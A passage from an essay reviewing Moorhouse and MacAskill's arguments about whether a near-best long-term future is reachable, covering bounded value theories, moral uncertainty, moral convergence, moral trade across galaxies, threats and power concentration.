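Moorhouse and MacAskill also give reasons to distrust the intuition. People often respond to large numbers as if they were small, and may not grasp the difference between one solar system and 10²². Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that we are also prone to think the next big improvement would make life almost perfect, but once we have it, we get used to it and notice what else could be better. People who had lived for a century in a utopia that now looks close to ideal might also see ways to improve it.

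That comparison is less helpful than it seems, because people who get used to good things may become dissatisfied even with a world close to the best. Their dissatisfaction is therefore poor evidence about how much better the world could be. The doubt about our intuitions for large numbers is stronger, but it applies to theories too. We have never had to compare futures on this scale, and a principle that works for a city or a country may fail for billions of galaxies.

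### If value has a ceiling

On a bounded view, value can't rise above some limit, so a society might get close to it with only a small share of the available resources. This might make a near-best future easy to reach, depending on what the limit applies to.

Suppose the bound applies to the value of the whole universe. For example, let that value be *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the total amount of good. This can never exceed 1. If civilisations elsewhere have already brought *x* to 1, the universe is worth 0.5. Suppose humanity could increase *x* by at most one millionth. The full increase would add 0.00000025 to the value of the universe, and half the increase would add half as much. The part of the curve that humanity can affect is so short that it's practically a straight line. This bounded view therefore has the same implications as a linear one, and common-sense utopia again gets a tiny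 score.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, proved similar results for a wide range of views on which the value of a world isn't a simple sum. One is average utilitarianism, which judges a population by its average wellbeing. They imagine ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1. Raising everyone to 2 gives an average of 2, while creating a hundred billion more people at 1.5 gives an average of about 1.45, so on this view it's better to help the existing people.

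Now suppose there are also a million billion beings elsewhere with an average wellbeing of 0. Helping the existing people gives an overall average of about 0.00002, and creating the new people gives about 0.00016. So with a large enough background population, the number of people matters even on a view where it seemed not to.

How large the background population must be depends on how many lives are at stake. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is at least substantially larger than the present and near-future human population, partly because so many animals have lived on Earth. But the argument about common-sense utopia needs a background population that is large compared with the population humanity might create around 10²² stars, and past animals may not be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill rely instead on cosmology. The universe is probably far larger than the part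 we can observe, and may be infinite. If so, it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations.

To avoid this result, the limit has to apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Such difference-making views ignore how much good there is elsewhere, but they can recommend options that are worse for the universe. Suppose we don't know whether the rest of the universe is worth 0 or 10, and each is equally likely:

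| Option | If the rest is worth 0 | If the rest is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Humanity adds 5, total 5 | Humanity adds 5, total 15 |
| B | Humanity adds 16, total 16 | Humanity subtracts 4, total 6 |

Suppose option A gives an even chance that the total value in the universe is 5 or 15, and option B gives an even chance that it is 6 or 16. Anyone who cares about the universe as a whole should choose B. But if humanity's contribution can't count for more than 5, A is worth 5 on average and B is worth 0.5. Preferring A violates what philosophers call stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some.

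### One bad star

Suppose we accept that problem and put the limit on humanity's contribution, low enough that a common-sense utopia gets halfway to it. The score then depends on how we combine good things with bad things, such as lives full of suffering. We could total the good and the bad separately, apply a limit to each total, and then subtract the bad from the good. Or we could subtract first and apply a limit only to the result.

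If goods and bads are totalled separately, a tiny proportion of bad can remove most of a future's value. Suppose *x* stars of good are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), and *x* stars of bad are worth −*x*/(1 + *x*). Common-sense utopia, which counts as one star of good, is then worth 0.5, and a civilisation that fills 10²² stars with good is worth almost exactly 1. But if just one of those stars is as bad as common-sense utopia is good, it subtracts 0.5, and the whole civilisation is worth no more than common-sense utopia. With nine such stars, it's worth only 0.1.

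Raising the ceiling doesn't solve the problem, because no ceiling makes common-sense utopia a great future while also making a single bad star unimportant. If it took a million stars of good to get halfway to the ceiling, a civilisation could tolerate many more bad stars, but common-sense utopia would be worth only about a millionth of the maximum value. The problem gets worse if there is no limit to how bad things can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this plausible, since we can always imagine a terrible world twice as large.

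A commenter on the forum summary found separate totals for good and bad implausible because it's unclear what to count. If we count moments, a headache in a wonderful life goes into the bad total. If we count whole lives, the headache doesn't, because the life is good overall. If we count galaxies, even a miserable life doesn't, as long as the lives around it are happy. The value of the future could therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, which is a serious problem for the claim that one part in 10²² is decisive.

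Bad things lower the score much less under joint totals. The civilisation with one bad star still scores almost exactly 1, because it contains far more good than bad. Even a future with a considerable share of bad things can be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this kind of view makes a great future easy to reach, but they think its drawbacks are too serious.

One problem is that a tiny change can greatly change a future's score. A future with a million galaxies of misery, and exactly enough happiness elsewhere to cancel it out, is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding one solar system with a common-sense utopia raises its value to 0.5. It seems strange that such a small addition could make a future that was no better than extinction mostly great.

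The same commenter suggested avoiding this by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. Adding one happy solar system to millions of galaxies barely changes the average or the size, so the score doesn't jump. MacAskill agreed that this works. He called it the simplest kind of variable-value view, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng first proposed, except that the commenter had removed the levelling off for worlds that are bad overall. But it still needs a limit on humanity's contribution alone, and it has another problem that MacAskill thought affected most views with a ceiling.

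If there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad, the worst feasible future could be 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. A one in ten thousand chance of the worst would then cancel out a near certainty of the best, and extinction could look like the safer choice. Limiting how bad a future can be avoids this problem but creates another. In a world already close to that limit, more misery hardly counts, so it could be right to risk an unlimited amount of extra suffering for an even chance of offsetting the suffering that already exists.

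These objections are serious, but linear views have equally strange consequences, such as favouring a 0.001% chance of a near-best future over a guaranteed utopia. It isn't obvious that someone should accept this but reject a view because it implies that one solar system can transform a future's score. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that few views make a great future easy to reach, but we can't infer how probable each view is by counting them.

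### When we don't know which theory is right

Someone who is unsure between theories could try to average their scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three theories, each with a probability of one third. One has no limits, one has only a ceiling, and one has both a ceiling and a floor:

| Future | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
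| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average for common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53, which makes it a mostly-great future. A gamble with a 54% chance of the best feasible future and a 46% chance of extinction would be very slightly better.

But this calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three theories, which the theories themselves don't imply. Each theory gives a way to compare futures with one another, but no way to convert its units into another theory's. We could instead assume that the difference between extinction and the worst feasible future matters equally on all three. We would then divide every number in the last column by 10,000, and common-sense utopia would be worth about 0.40 times as much as the best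 feasible future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also try matching the theories in pairs. Suffering is bad in proportion to its amount under both the theory with no limits and the one with only a ceiling, so perhaps the worst future is equally bad under both. To put them on one scale, we multiply every number in the first column by 10,000. The two theories with a ceiling already give good futures the same values, so we leave their numbers unchanged. The best feasible future now has a combined score of 10,000 + 1 + 1, and common-sense utopia has 1 + 0.8 + 0.8, so common-sense utopia is worth about 0.0003 of the best.

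So the same theories and probabilities could give an answer of 0.53 or 0.0003, depending on the scale. The choice of scale can also reverse a decision. A cautious option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious option offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we treat near-best as best and dystopia as the worst feasible future, the first scale favours the cautious option, which is worth 0.53 compared with about −333 for the ambitious one. The scale from matching in pairs favours the ambitious option, which is worth 0.50 compared with 0.05 for the cautious one.

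MacAskill thinks it would be "a big mistake" to use the scale that gives 0.53. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a theory that sets no limit on value, that discovery made the best feasible future over a billion times better. The scale fixes the best future at 1, so everything else on that theory has to shrink, and the theory loses almost all its influence over ordinary choices. It would be odd for a theory on which scale matters to count for less because the universe turned out to be bigger.

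This is a good argument against fixing the scale by the best future, but it doesn't establish the alternative, matching in pairs. Matching in pairs gives the theory with no limits thousands of times more influence than the others, so that theory largely decides the result even if we think it's probably false. A footnote in Forethought's essay mentions one way to resist this. Before learning anything about the world, someone who held a theory with no limits would want it to have the most influence in worlds where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. In exchange, it would have very little influence here. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid drawing strong conclusions from any of these methods, but they think the most plausible ones give more weight to theories with no limits when we compare good futures, and so give common-sense utopia a value below 0.53.

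### Is "mediocre" the right word?

A future can score low compared with the best possible one and still be far from what people would call bad. One forum post used the word "mediocre" for a future in which humans spread to every reachable galaxy, with ten billion happy people around each star. With 10²² stars, that would be 10³² people at a time. Its author estimated that using all the energy to produce good experiences would create at least 10¹⁵ times more value.

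Several readers objected. One thought that a superintelligence with normal human values would be a big win, and that many people would find a world of blissful brains without love, friendship or challenges quite undesirable. Another said that turning all of nature into simulated brains sounded like a nightmare. These readers thought the supposedly mediocre future was much better than the supposedly ideal one. They rejected the moral view behind the score as well as the wording.

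Other people might accept the score but still think it leaves something out. It's useful for setting priorities, but it's a poor guide to whether we should be glad of the future we get. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse called this omission a "missing mood" and warned against taking a tiny fraction to mean an empty future.

Moorhouse also listed some views on which a person could still expect a great future. One is held by people who mostly want their own "neck of the woods" to go well. They would consider the future great if their part of it were as they wanted and the rest contained nothing morally repugnant. The other views rely on people coming to agree, or on trade between people with different values. He thought all of them may be harder to defend than they first appear, but were "not totally doomed".

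Another participant accepted that a near-best future is a narrow target, but doubted that people should aim at it. *No Easy Eutopia* compares such a future to an uninhabited island that an expedition is trying to reach. The participant instead compared society to a ship already passing through better and worse waters, and suggested that if we will probably miss the island, perhaps we should improve the ship and look for a very good place that is easier to reach.

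Moorhouse agreed that the comparison with an island was misleading in some ways. It suggests that only arrival counts, when the voyage can also go well or badly, and it divides futures too sharply into success and failure. He also denied that people should do whatever makes a great future most likely. Handing all power to one group might raise the chance slightly, but it could do great harm if the group chose badly. He sees making great futures more likely as only a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, and thinks people should drop it when it doesn't do that.

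He hoped that aiming for a great future and improving the likely one would require similar actions in practice, such as preventing a few people from taking control. The other participant pointed him to the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement can lead away from the ideal. Earthly Utopia, the bargain in which people never use resources from outside the solar system, could be an example. It might prevent wars over other stars and so make the typical future safer, but on a linear view people would also give up almost everything they could have achieved.

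## Whether people in control would agree on the good or bargain their way to it

Even if very few possible futures are near-best, people might still reach one. People can reliably achieve a rare outcome if they aim for it, as aircraft engineers have shown, and natural selection produced wings more than once without anyone aiming for them. Whether people reach a near-best future depends on what those in control want, and on what they do when they want different things.

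In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people in power probably won't come to agree on what is best. They see more hope in bargains, provided at least a few of those people have the right values and can trade with the rest.

### What agreement would have to achieve

Moral convergence happens when people with different starting points come to hold the same moral view and act on it. To produce a near-best future, the view would also have to be correct, and most of the people with power would have to share it. It would then hardly matter who was in charge. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future, because they expected the dictator to work out what was best and then want to do it.

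That requires an unusual motive. Someone who fights poverty because she cares about poor people might carry on even if she learned that something else would do far more good, whereas someone who fights it because she wants to do whatever is best would switch. Philosophers call the second motive wanting the good *de dicto*. It matters because nobody yet knows what a near-best future contains, so people attached to particular causes could reach one only by luck. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people today want more of various things they like, including their own power.

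### The agreement we already have

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. This might suggest that humans already share most of their values.

But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree to pursue them without agreeing on what to use them for. People with different theories of wellbeing will all pay for hospitals, but they would design very different minds if they were creating new ones. The agreement may not last once people have all the health and wealth they can use.

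Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pushed hard against it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation that ended the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Groups that no longer needed each other's goodwill would have less reason to conform.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could move further apart as they reflect more. They compare this to two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles. In a footnote, they model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time.

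The result depends on assuming that nothing pulls the walkers together. Suppose each century of thought moves a person's view one unit in a random direction. After 10,000 centuries, two people who started together will typically be about 140 units apart. Now suppose that good arguments also move each person a tenth of the remaining distance to the truth each century. The two will then typically stay only about three units apart, however long they continue. So the fact that we have reflected only briefly is a reason to distrust present agreement, but it doesn't show whether longer reflection would move people's views apart or bring them together.

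### Moral progress judged by its own products

Past moral progress might be evidence of such a pull. Over the past few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and accepted the equality of women. Even dictatorships now commonly pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago.

We are poor judges of this trend because it shaped us. Whatever values had won, people brought up with them would probably look back and see progress. If Germany had won the Second World War, people today might hold much more authoritarian values and be equally pleased with their history. Our approval is therefore weak evidence that values move towards the truth over time, though we can still think that abolishing slavery was an improvement.

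The cause of the trend matters too. Liberal values may have spread because they made industrial societies richer, or because countries that wanted to trade had reasons to become more alike. Either cause could disappear in a world where machines do the work. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly argues that a historical tendency towards agreement isn't enough to defend moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. We also need to know how the agreement came about.

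Values may not even be converging overall. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite work by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who found that Western countries and the rest of the world have grown further apart over the past 40 years on questions such as divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia. Moorhouse and MacAskill have not checked the study, and the result could depend on which values researchers measure.

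A total utilitarian might also see the shift to small families as a decline, where others see progress, because it has left total wellbeing far lower than it could have been. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the United States would now have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to exist.

Even real progress may have depended on enslaved people, workers and women protesting and organising on their own behalf. That won't work for the remaining problems. Chickens can't protest, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Future engineers could design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain, and people who will never exist can't object to not being created.

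### Better advice

Superintelligent advisers could help people agree on what is good. Perhaps moral questions have stayed open so long because human brains are bad at philosophy. Nick Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. An AI system might correct our factual mistakes, point out contradictions in our views, and simulate how each of us would think after a million years of reflection. If most moral disagreement comes from errors that people would recognise when shown them, good advice should remove most of it.

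People may not want that kind of advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. Similarly, if you were buying your partner a birthday present and suspected that after many years of ethical reflection you would give the money to strangers instead, you would probably still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would find their ideally reflective selves alien and ignore what those selves recommended.

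An adviser's explanation may not help if the argument takes a million years to appreciate, much as it would be hard to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. Stefan Torges similarly argues, in a November 2026 essay for Forethought, that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". If people's values change mainly through experience, a summary of someone else's reflection may not sway them.

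People follow medical advice without understanding it because they want to be healthy and trust doctors to know how. They could defer to a moral adviser in the same way, but only if they already wanted to do whatever was best. The advice would be most useful to people who want that, and they seem to be rare.

### More money

Abundance might make altruism easier. Most people want some things for themselves and some for others, and more money adds less and less to their own comfort, so even weakly altruistic people might give away almost everything in a rich enough society. Suppose a person's benefit from personal spending grows with its logarithm, while each dollar she gives away does the same amount of good. If spending and giving an extra dollar are equally attractive once she has spent $1 million on herself, she gives away nothing when she has $100,000, 90% when she has $10 million, and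 99.9% when she has $1 billion.

Today's richest people don't behave like this. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at an assumed return of 5%. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that return. The $50 billion is a rough estimate. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that billionaires gave about a quarter of it because they hold around a quarter of that group's wealth.

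The 6% figure may understate billionaires' generosity, because they reinvest most of their income. Their giving is perhaps 20–50% of what they spend, which implies total spending of $100–250 billion. Some of the reinvested money may go to charity later, or it may go to heirs or stay in companies they want to control. The figures are a reason to doubt that wealth automatically produces altruism, but they don't show what people would do with the resources of a galaxy.

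People could also find selfish uses for a galaxy. Someone might want twice as many blissful copies of himself, or a bigger collection than his rival's. MacAskill imagines people collecting galaxies like stamps. The argument from abundance does show that most of the resources will go to the wants that are hardest to satisfy. Those wants could be altruistic, but they could also come from vanity or a mistaken ideology.

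Patient people might gradually come to control more of the world, and altruists have a reason to be patient. Suppose two people have equal fortunes that earn 5% a year, and one spends 4% of his fortune each year while the other spends 1%. After 20 years, the patient one is 1.8 times as rich. After 500 years, she is about two million times as rich. But if people divide up space within a few decades, there won't be time for this to matter. Patience is also just as useful to someone whose long-term goals are selfish.

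### If there are moral facts, and if there aren't

Whether anything leads people to the same moral view depends partly on whether there are moral facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people are unlikely to agree on a near-best future whether or not such facts exist.

If there are moral facts, careful thinkers may well discover them, but the truth could be strange and demanding. Internalists think that sincerely believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people who like their lives have a reason not to learn what morality demands, just as many of us already dislike hearing how much we ought to give to charity. Externalists think that someone can accept a moral claim without being motivated to act on it, so a whole society might learn the moral truth and not act on it.

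If there are no moral facts, the obvious alternative is subjectivism, on which what is good for a person to promote depends on what they would want after thinking in the way they find best. This narrows the gap between what is good and what people are motivated to do, but it gives people less reason to reach the same views. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They would also have to decide how far to trust their first intuitions and how much they are willing to change. If there were ten such questions, each with two reasonable and equally likely answers, two people answering independently would have about a one in a thousand chance of agreeing on all ten.

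How bad a near miss would be depends on how much better the best experiences are than the next best. If most good experiences are of similar value, two utilitarians who choose different experiences to create will each see the other's galaxies as a success. Moorhouse and MacAskill's pessimism therefore relies on their claim that a few uses of resources are vastly better than the rest.

Some commenters replied that they expect to still care about other people getting what they want after reflection, which would make disagreement less harmful. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be a best friend forever. They warn that reflection could change both people almost beyond recognition. That's a fair warning, but caring about other people's wishes may last longer than a taste for a particular kind of experience, because it doesn't require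 the two people to stay alike.

If moral facts exist, the outlook is also less bleak than it sounds. The moral truth might be less alien than Moorhouse and MacAskill expect. People also wouldn't need to care about it more than anything else, because someone with a galaxy to spare and few other uses for it could do a great deal of good even if only weakly motivated.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that enough reflection would more likely lead to either very little agreement or broad agreement among many kinds of mind than to the commonly expected result, in which humans agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. Shared human nature is too vague to settle every detail of a near-best future, so people would have to reach agreement for some other reason, such as the strength of the arguments or the felt quality of good experiences. Those reasons might lead other minds to the same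 view. If this is right, human control does less to secure good values than people tend to assume, because many successors would reach the same view if agreement is broad, and the outcome would depend on which humans are in control if there is almost none.

### Whether people could avoid moral arguments

Goldstein and Salib doubt that people could hide from unwelcome moral truths for long. If a visionary retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs, his moral tradition may die with him. An evangelist gains followers by talking to anyone who will listen, but any of those conversations might change his mind. Groups that argue openly should therefore outgrow groups that don't. If open argument also favours true beliefs over ones that merely spread well, moral progress should follow.

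That last condition matters most, and competition alone doesn't guarantee it. Groups can also avoid argument without losing much. The Amish, for example, limit their contact with outside ideas but still trade with their neighbours, and their population doubles roughly every 20 years. In future, people could send AI agents to negotiate for them and never hear a moral argument. Competition between moral traditions may also take centuries, and people might make the most important decisions before then.

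Goldstein and Salib's reply covers only people who avoid the truth because it would motivate them. It doesn't help if people can learn the truth and stay unmoved, or if there is no truth to learn. They don't need it to cover those cases, because they think markets and democracy would serve people well even without moral progress, which is a claim more about institutions than about agreement.

Early agreement could even be harmful. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post about a draft paper by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, describes their argument that society gains when people care intensely about different things. Some people cure cancer, others help the homeless, and a few explore unusual moral ideas, most of which are mistaken but occasionally a real advance. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* applies similar reasoning to whoever holds power after a rapid advance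 in AI. A lone dictator might hear only from human and AI flatterers, while rulers who disagreed could challenge one another.

### Trading across moral differences

People who never agree may still be able to help one another. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they consider much more important.

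Even people with opposing goals can gain from trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a campaign for gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, so both prefer to send the combined $2,000 to Oxfam.

The gains could be far larger in space. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and cares almost nothing about what happens elsewhere. Another group is total utilitarian, and values each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach equally. Assume that each group finds the other's preferred use of resources almost worthless:

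| Arrangement | Value to the common-sense group | Value to the utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| The common-sense group decides everything | About 100% | About 0% |
| The utilitarians decide everything | About 0% | 100% |
| A coin toss decides who rules | 50% | 50% |
| One group gets the Milky Way, the other gets the rest | About 100% | 99.999999995% |

The utilitarians can get this deal even if they have little power. If they start with a claim to 0.1% of everything, they can offer their 0.1% of the Milky Way in exchange for all the other galaxies. The common-sense group benefits because it values the extra share of the Milky Way and doesn't value the other galaxies. The utilitarians end up with about a thousand times as much as they started with. This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill can be hopeful about a minority with the right values, even one as small as a millionth of the population.

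The bargain works because the two groups want different things. Groups can also differ in their patience, their tolerance for risk, or whether they want rocky planets or untouched landscapes. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy both sides. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

Ord thought lack of trust was the main practical obstacle. Victoria needs to know that Paul has given up meat and that he wouldn't have done so anyway. The second is much harder to establish, and even Paul may not be sure. AI systems could monitor promises and enforce contracts, but they might still struggle to work out what someone would have done without a deal.

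Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour, because someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord doubted that moral trade would ever bring gains as large as ordinary trade does, though he was not considering a future in which people trade over whole galaxies.

### When everyone wants the same galaxies

Moral trade is much harder between two linear views that want the same resources for different purposes. Suppose Ann wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with one kind of experience, and Ben wants to fill them with another. If Ann gives Ben a galaxy, he gains exactly as much as she loses. They could fill all the galaxies with a mixture that they both like, but this is better than splitting the galaxies equally only if each of them values the mixture more than half as much as their favourite. Even a perfect mixture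 would only double what each of them gets from an equal split. If the best use of resources is very specific, a good mixture may not exist.

Having similar goals doesn't help groups bargain. Two groups that want to fill space with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Such conflicts may become more common as people get richer. Once they have satisfied every want that has a limit, they will care more about their unlimited wants. The timing of a bargain therefore matters. If people divided up space while more money could still buy them better food and housing, many would sell their claim to distant galaxies cheaply, but later they might want every galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that people with the right altruistic values are about ten times as common among those with linear views as in the whole population. If such people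 are one in 1,000 overall, they would control about 1% of the resources that people with linear views compete for.

Goldstein and Salib object that this treats the total as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and they would need to agree only on the terms for exchanging what they learned. Both would gain, because new technology would let them reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried those galaxies out of reach, and do more with the galaxies they already had.

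Goldstein and Salib are right that two people with linear views can still gain from trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that large gains are unlikely, and they allow for mixtures that both sides value. But the gains Goldstein and Salib describe have a limit. Suppose Ann and Ben each control half of the galaxies and, working alone, would each achieve 60% of what is possible with their half. By sharing technology, they each achieve 90%. Each goes from 30% to 45% of the best future by their own standards, a big improvement but still less than half.

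Someone who controls 1% of the galaxies gets only 1% of the best future, even with perfect technology. Specialisation makes people better at using what they have, while the deal over the Milky Way also moves resources to the people who value them most. The gains from specialisation may run out when there is nothing left to invent. Galaxies become unreachable over billions of years, so a year's delay loses a very small part of the total.

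### Paying for what everyone values a little

People with linear views may have more to gain from goods they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations. Acting alone, each chooses the simulations. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to them, and so is 1,000 times better off by their own standards.

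This deal requires only a weak preference that everyone shares and enough people to make up for its weakness. Unlike looking for a mixture, it doesn't require anyone to design one thing that satisfies a million tastes. With fewer than 1,000 people in this example, the deal wouldn't be worth making.

Each person would do even better by breaking the agreement while everyone else kept it. A contract that takes effect only if all million people sign would remove that temptation, but a single refusal would block it. If each person independently has a 99.999% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is about 0.005%. A contract that needs only 90% of them to sign could survive some refusals, but it gives each person a reason to leave contributing to others. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that nobody asks them to contribute.

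Forethought's essay therefore favours governments that can tax people to pay for goods they vote for. It also discusses a more speculative solution, which applies if the universe is vast and contains many people who reason as you do. Your decision to contribute would then be evidence that they will contribute too, which on some theories of rational choice gives you a reason to do it.

The result depends on people responding to a better deal. If someone always spends 5% on moral causes and 95% on herself, however much good a dollar does, a deal that multiplies the effect of her giving won't lead her to give more. Many people behave roughly this way now. People may also prefer a narrower deal. A nationalist who values a national project 100 times as much as a universal one gets more from an agreement with a billion compatriots than from one with all ten billion people.

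The values people share may also not be the best ones. People might agree to leave most of space as a nature reserve, or to punish wrongdoers excessively. Even so, these gains answer the problem of linear views better than specialisation does, because they change what people do with their galaxies.

### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a huge number of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Both outcomes are worse by Bob's values than if Alice didn't exist.

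Even rare threats can greatly reduce the value of the future if bad things count for more than good ones. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98 of what it could have been. If bad things count 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1.00, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction.

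People with good values may be especially vulnerable to threats. They are probably less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources even if no threat were carried out. A group whose members care about the same goods is also easier to threaten as a whole.

Laws could help, and most countries already ban blackmail and threats of violence. But it's hard to distinguish a threat from a tough negotiating position, and groups that benefit from threats may not accept a ban. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the problem closely. Few people have written about it publicly, partly because discussing threats could make them more likely.

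### Bans and small groups

A majority could prevent a good bargain without threatening anyone. Suppose 60 of 100 voters would each pay $1 to ban an activity that the other 40 each value at $1,000. The ban is worth $60 to the majority and costs the minority $40,000, but it passes. If the law allowed it, the minority could pay each of the 60 voters $10 to oppose the ban, which would cost each minority member only $15. Without such deals, the most valuable activities could be illegal everywhere. MacAskill compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist might see as a ban on some of the best things money can buy.

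Concentrated power creates a different problem, because nobody in a small ruling group may have the right values. Forethought's essay on moral diversity has a simple model of this. "Bodhisattvas" have the correct values and want to use as much of space as possible. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, and "easygoers" care only about nearby galaxies. The easygoers leave the distant galaxies to the others, who divide them in proportion to their numbers. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the results are:

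| People sharing power | Chance of at least one bodhisattva | Average share of possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Sharing power more widely helps until the group is likely to include a bodhisattva or a rival. After that, it makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average. The proportion of rivals limits the average share, which could never rise above about 1% if one person in 100 were a rival.

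The essay also considers "destroyers", who would ruin everything if they could. When a single person can do that, adding more people eventually does more harm than good. Overall, groups of between 10,000 and a million people do best in the model.

These numbers are little more than guesses. The essay's estimates of how common bodhisattvas are run from one person in four to one in a million. The model also assumes that rulers are chosen at random from humanity. People who seize power together usually have similar backgrounds and opinions, so 1,000 of them might offer no more variety than a few dozen people chosen at random. The essay argues that the best number is probably higher than the models suggest, partly because they leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it. The much firmer conclusion is that rule by a handful of people would leave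 very little chance of a good bargain.

### Whether self-interest could be enough

Perhaps nobody needs to aim at the good. Almost no one set out to make the whole world rich, but people who wanted money for themselves traded with one another, and humanity became vastly richer. People who pursued their own wellbeing with help from superintelligence might produce a near-best future in the same way.

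Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two views that, if both are true, could let people reach a good future by pursuing their own interests. The first is that the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing. The second is that anyone who has a truly good experience can tell how good it is. People looking for a better life would then find the same wonderful experiences that an altruist would have chosen for them.

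But even on those views, the best experiences may be impossible for anything like a human mind, just as a bat can't find out what it's like to be a person and still be a bat. Someone who cared only about herself would have no reason to create other beings who could have those experiences.

Self-interest also gives people little reason to create extra happy lives that bring them no benefit, and it could lead them to create miserable digital servants. If value grows with the number of good lives, ten billion contented people who each looked after themselves would achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value.

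Some valuable things might still come about as by-products. Almost any large project requires knowledge and engineering, so if those are good in themselves, people will create some value whatever they are trying to do. But they will probably stop when they have enough for their purposes, and so create less than people who pursued knowledge and engineering for their own sake.

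## Whether markets and democracy would steer the far future well

Trade made the world rich within a framework of property, courts and elected governments. Goldstein and Salib expect that framework to keep working when people share the world with AI systems and settle other stars. In *Liberalism Forever*, they define liberalism as a market economy under democratic government, and democracy as elections plus limits on power, such as the separation of powers. They ask which institutions are most likely to lead to good futures, and leave open what the best future would contain.

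They take the standard arguments for markets and democracy, identify the conditions each one depends on, and ask whether those conditions would survive advanced AI, the settlement of space and explosive economic growth. They state the mechanism before deciding which differences matter, which is close to what Hesse and Bartha ask of a good analogy.

### Marx's forecast

Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Marx. He saw industrialisation pushing wages down and concentrating capital and power, and he predicted a crisis that only a new kind of society could resolve. Wages are now far higher than in his day, and more people share political power. They think Marx went wrong because he couldn't foresee how markets and elected governments would respond. Nobody in his time could have imagined, for example, that jobs like coal mining might give way to jobs like ultrasound technician.

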